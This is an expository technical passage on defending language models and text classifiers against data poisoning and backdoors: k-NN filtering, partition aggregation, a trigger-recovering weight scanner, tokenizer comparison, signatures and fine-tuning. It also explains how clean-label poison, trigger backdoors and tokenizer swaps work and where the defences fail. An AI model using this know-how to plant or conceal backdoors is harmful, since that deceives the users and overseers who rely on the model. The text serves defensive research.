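Single-sentence poison has to lie close to a target with a different label, and a defender can search the training data for such sentences. *Deep k-NN Defense Against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks* (Peri, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) applies this idea to images. Its filter finds the k nearest other examples to each training example in the feature space. If the example's label differs from the most common label among those neighbors, the filter discards it before training.

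Suppose k is 3 and an attacker has placed two poisons labelled "positive" among negative reviews.

| Sentence | Its label | Labels of its three nearest neighbours | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| First poison | Positive | Positive (the other poison), negative, negative | Discard |
| Second poison | Positive | Positive (the other poison), negative, negative | Discard |
| Genuine review beside the poisons | Negative | Positive, positive, negative | Discard by mistake |
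| Genuine review farther away | Negative | Negative, negative, negative | Keep |

With a third poison in the same spot, each poison would have two poisons among its three neighbours and would survive. Defenders therefore need k to be more than twice the number of poisons. They don't know that number, so in practice they pick a large k.

Peri and colleagues tested the filter on CIFAR-10 against the feature collision and convex polytope attacks. They used only poison sets that had succeeded against an undefended network.

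| Filter | Feature collision poisons removed (of 800) | Clean images removed (%) | Convex polytope poisons removed (of 510) | Clean images removed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 799 | 0.6 | 510 | 4.3 |
| Distance from the average of the class | 395 | 1.0 | 509 | 9.1 |
| Random removal | 84 | 10.0 | 47 | 10.0 |

Every attack failed after nearest-neighbour filtering. The simpler filter in the second row discards the examples farthest from their class average. It worked almost as well against the convex polytope attack but missed half of the feature collision poisons.

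The filter would probably work on the poison made by Gan and colleagues. Their two-dimensional plot of the SST-2 data shows clean positive and negative sentences in two separate clusters, with the poisons, all labelled "positive", in the negative cluster near the target. The filter detects this pattern, and with 40 poisons a k of just over 80 should be enough if the other neighbours are negative. It is unclear whether anyone has tried this.

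The choice of k would need care. Peri and colleagues recommend a k between one and two times the size of the largest class. SST-2 has only two classes, and if they are about equal in size, the upper end of that range covers practically the whole training set. Every sentence would then have practically the same neighbours, so their vote would give no useful information about any particular sentence.

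The filter also did worse when the target's class was much smaller than the others, because the poisons then had too few clean neighbours to outnumber them. This could matter for offensive posts, which are usually rarer than inoffensive ones. For images, duplicating examples from the small class until the classes were equal in size solved the problem.

In the feature collision test, the researchers computed the feature space with a network trained only on clean data. A defender who suspects the training set may have no such data, and would then have to rely on a model from another source.

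Peri and colleagues call their filter a baseline and warn that it may fail against poison that does not cluster near the target. Wallace and colleagues' concealed poison might be an example, since much of it lay far from the sentences it affected.

### Tests on text

*Adversarial Clean Label Backdoor Attacks and Defenses on Text Classification Systems* reports the closest test on text, but its attack has a trigger, the string "cf", and its defence uses nearest neighbours to classify the test sentences rather than to filter the training set. Each test sentence received the most common label among its k nearest training sentences. On SST-2, a k of 10 reduced the ASR from 100% to 21% and accuracy from 95% to 89%. On a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy fell from 84% to 46% because the nearest sentences were often irrelevant.

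This version of the defence could backfire against single-sentence poison. The attacker has surrounded the target with about 40 wrongly labelled sentences, which could win a vote among its 10 or even 50 nearest neighbours. A filter avoids this problem by checking the neighbours of each poison and removing the poisons before the target is classified. Measuring distances with a different model might also help, since the poisons may not be close to the target in that model's feature space.

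The same study found that perplexity is a poor way to search training data for poisons. Only 3 of the 100 sentences with the highest perplexity were poisons, and someone would have to read about 20,000 sentences to find 80% of the poisons. The search would be even harder for single-sentence poison on SST-2, which has a lower average perplexity than ordinary sentences.

A defender can also limit the influence of poison without finding it. In deep partition aggregation, the defender splits the training set into separate parts, trains one model on each, and lets the models vote. A poison can affect only the model whose part contains it, so n poisons can change at most n votes. If the right label would win by more than 2n votes without the poisons, they can't change the result. For example, 40 poisons could turn a vote of 95 to 5 into 55 to 45, which leaves the label unchanged.

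This guarantee holds even if the poison is fluent and correctly labelled, but each model has little data to learn from. With 100 models, the SST-2 set that Gan and colleagues used would give each one only 69 sentences, too few for a reliable classifier. *Adversarial Clean Label Backdoor Attacks and Defenses on Text Classification Systems* used a larger version with about 60,600 sentences. Against a clean-label attack with a trigger, using 100 models reduced the ASR to 17% but lowered accuracy by about 7 points. With 5 models, the ASR was 77%. Training 20 models took 13 hours, compared with an hour and a half for one.

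The researchers also translated the training set into French and back before training. This worked better against the trigger than translating only the test sentences, leaving an ASR of 36% rather than 42%. It might work well against single-sentence poison, which relies on careful wording to stay near the target, but Gan and colleagues back-translated only the test sentence.

### Scanning the weights

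Someone who downloads a finished model usually can't inspect its training data. In *The Trigger in the Haystack* (February 2026), Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft present a scanner that needs only the model files. It relies on two observations: language models with trained backdoors tend to memorise their poisoned training examples, and they process a trigger differently from other text.

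The scanner first gives the model only the formatting that normally comes before a user's message, and lets the model continue. It repeats this with 510 different settings for choosing the next token. The resulting texts often contain memorised poison, including the trigger. The scanner then collects strings that recur across these texts and tests each one as a possible trigger by placing it before ordinary questions. Leaving out some corrections, it gives a string x the score

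γA + δH + ζD,

where γ, δ and ζ are fixed weights. A low score is suspicious.

A measures attention, the extent to which the model uses one token when it processes another. In a model with a backdoor, the trigger's tokens attend to one another, but the tokens of the question hardly attend to them. In a plot of the attention between all pairs of tokens, this appears as two separate triangles. H is the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities,

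H = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + …).

H is log 8, or about 2.1, when eight tokens are equally likely, and 0 when one token has probability 1. A trigger that forces a fixed answer therefore pushes H toward 0. D is based on the probability of the model's normal answer, which falls when a trigger takes effect.

The scanner keeps the ten strings with the lowest scores and checks whether any of them substantially changes the model's answers. It doesn't have to recover the exact trigger. In the smallest model, with 270 million parameters, one of the trigger's five tokens activated the backdoor about half the time.

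Bullwinkel and colleagues ran their scanner on 41 models whose backdoor made them repeat a fixed hateful sentence, and it detected 36 (88%). It missed the other five because it either failed to isolate the trigger from the leaked text or ranked the trigger below the top ten. It also detected five of six models that wrote insecure code when a certain phrase appeared.

The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but this is a small sample. A scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of 13. Even a 1% false alarm rate would produce more than 2,000 false alarms across the 226,310 GGUF repositories that Hugging Face hosted in November.

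The scanner works best when the trigger is a fixed string and the output is always the same, as The Hacker News also reports. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the memorisation step on a vaguer trigger, a user's obsession with a fictional franchise. Of 512 texts that the model wrote without a prompt, only one was related to the backdoor, and that one would not have activated it. This suggests that a backdoor with a meaning-based trigger may leave little text to find, though the test did not cover the whole scanner. Bullwinkel and colleagues add that an attacker could train a model to ignore approximate versions of its trigger.

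The scanner does not suit single-sentence poison in a classifier, because a classifier writes no text that could leak its training data and there is no trigger string to recover. It should also find nothing in a model with an altered vocabulary table, because the attacker has done no training. The weights therefore contain no memorised poison, and a swapped word behaves like any other word. This is an inference from the scanner's design, as the reported experiments use models with trained backdoors.

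Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) distinguishes behaviour that an attacker trains into the weights from malware in the model files, which it leaves to ordinary malware scanners. An altered vocabulary table fits neither category, because it involves no training and contains no program.

### Comparing the tokenizer with the original

Huang and colleagues propose two defences but test neither. Repositories could verify who owns or developed a model before publishing it, or they could run many test inputs through every uploaded model. Huang and colleagues concede that such testing would be expensive and could not guarantee finding a backdoor. A tester would also have trouble recognising a backdoor's effect, since a favourable review labelled "negative" could be an ordinary mistake.

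A user who has the original tokenizer can check much more directly. If T₀ is the original vocabulary table and T is the downloaded one, a short program can list every piece of text s for which

T(s) ≠ T₀(s),

along with any piece that appears in only one table. In the earlier six-word example, this list would contain "good", "great", "bad" and "awful", but not "film" or "the". A real table has tens of thousands of entries, which a computer can compare almost instantly. The list also reveals which words the attacker chose.

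Comparing hashes, or checksums, is even simpler. Changing a single token id changes a file's hash, and two files with the same hash are, for practical purposes, identical. A different hash does not prove tampering, because saving the same table in another layout also changes the hash. Comparing the entries can then show whether the table itself has changed. GGUF files also require comparing entries, because a combined file cannot have the same hash as the developer's separate files.

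An attacker could also alter a tokenizer's other rules, such as those for capital letters. Running a large sample of text through both tokenizers and comparing the token ids would catch any change that affects the sample.

Users can often get a trusted copy of the tokenizer even for an obscure model, because developers who fine-tune a public model usually keep its tokenizer and the original is available from whoever made the base model. This doesn't work if the developer built a new vocabulary, perhaps for legal or medical text. Huang and colleagues suggest that attackers could advertise a model as unique in its field, which would also make a reference copy harder to find.

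The table is hard to check without a reference, because token ids are arbitrary and "good" could just as well be 4 as 1. The user could check whether the embedding of "good" lies near those of similar words, but the embeddings of opposites often lie close together too.

### What a signature can prove

A signature can show that files have not changed since a particular publisher released them. Typically, the publisher hashes every file and signs the list of hashes with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can verify the signature and compare the listed hashes with those of the downloaded files. If someone has swapped two vocabulary entries since the release, the tokenizer file's hash no longer matches.

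The list has to include the tokenizer. A signature that covers only the weights would remain valid after the attack by Huang and colleagues, because the attack doesn't change the weights.

*A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, from 2026, recommends signed files and a software bill of materials (an inventory of a product's components) to protect against tokenizer tampering. This recommendation doesn't show how many publishers sign their models or how many users check the signatures. Cornelißen's checksum match used hashes in a more limited way, and an attacker can avoid such a match by changing any part of the file.

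A valid signature does not make a model safe. Attackers can sign their own models, and an honest publisher can unknowingly sign a poisoned one. The latter can happen with single-sentence poison, because the victim trains the model and would then sign it. Signing the dataset doesn't help either if it was already poisoned.

### Whether further training removes the attacks

Many users fine-tune a downloaded model on their own data, which might remove a backdoor by accident. Gan and colleagues recommend fine-tuning untrusted models or fine-pruning them, which also removes neurons that clean inputs rarely activate. They don't test either defense against their own attack.

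The earlier formula suggests that fine-tuning could work if the new data contain text similar to the target. In the example with invented numbers, suppose that training on the edited sentence has just raised the target's logit to 0.1, so the model labels it positive. The clean negative sentence at (−1.2, 1) now has a probability of about 0.45 of being positive. One training step on it lowers the target's logit by

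0.1 × 0.45 × 3.2 = 0.14,

which restores the right label. A poisoned model that is more confident about the target would need more steps. If the user's data contain nothing similar to the target, the wrong label may well survive.

Backdoors with triggers can be harder to remove this way. Yang and colleagues' altered word vector and *MetaBackdoor*'s length trigger, for example, both persisted. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite earlier work by Hubinger and colleagues in which several kinds of safety training failed to remove backdoors from language models, and one kind made them harder to detect. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) also concludes that ordinary safety fine-tuning is unreliable for removing backdoors, but notes that a specialised method worked better without knowledge of the trigger.

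After the attack by Huang and colleagues, fine-tuning can teach the model the new meaning of a common word's token id, but a minor politician's name would rarely or never appear in the fine-tuning data.

Restoring the original tokenizer removes the attack completely and needs no training, since the weights were never altered. The best time to do this is before fine-tuning, because a model that has adapted to the swapped ids would misread the same words again once it got the original tokenizer back.
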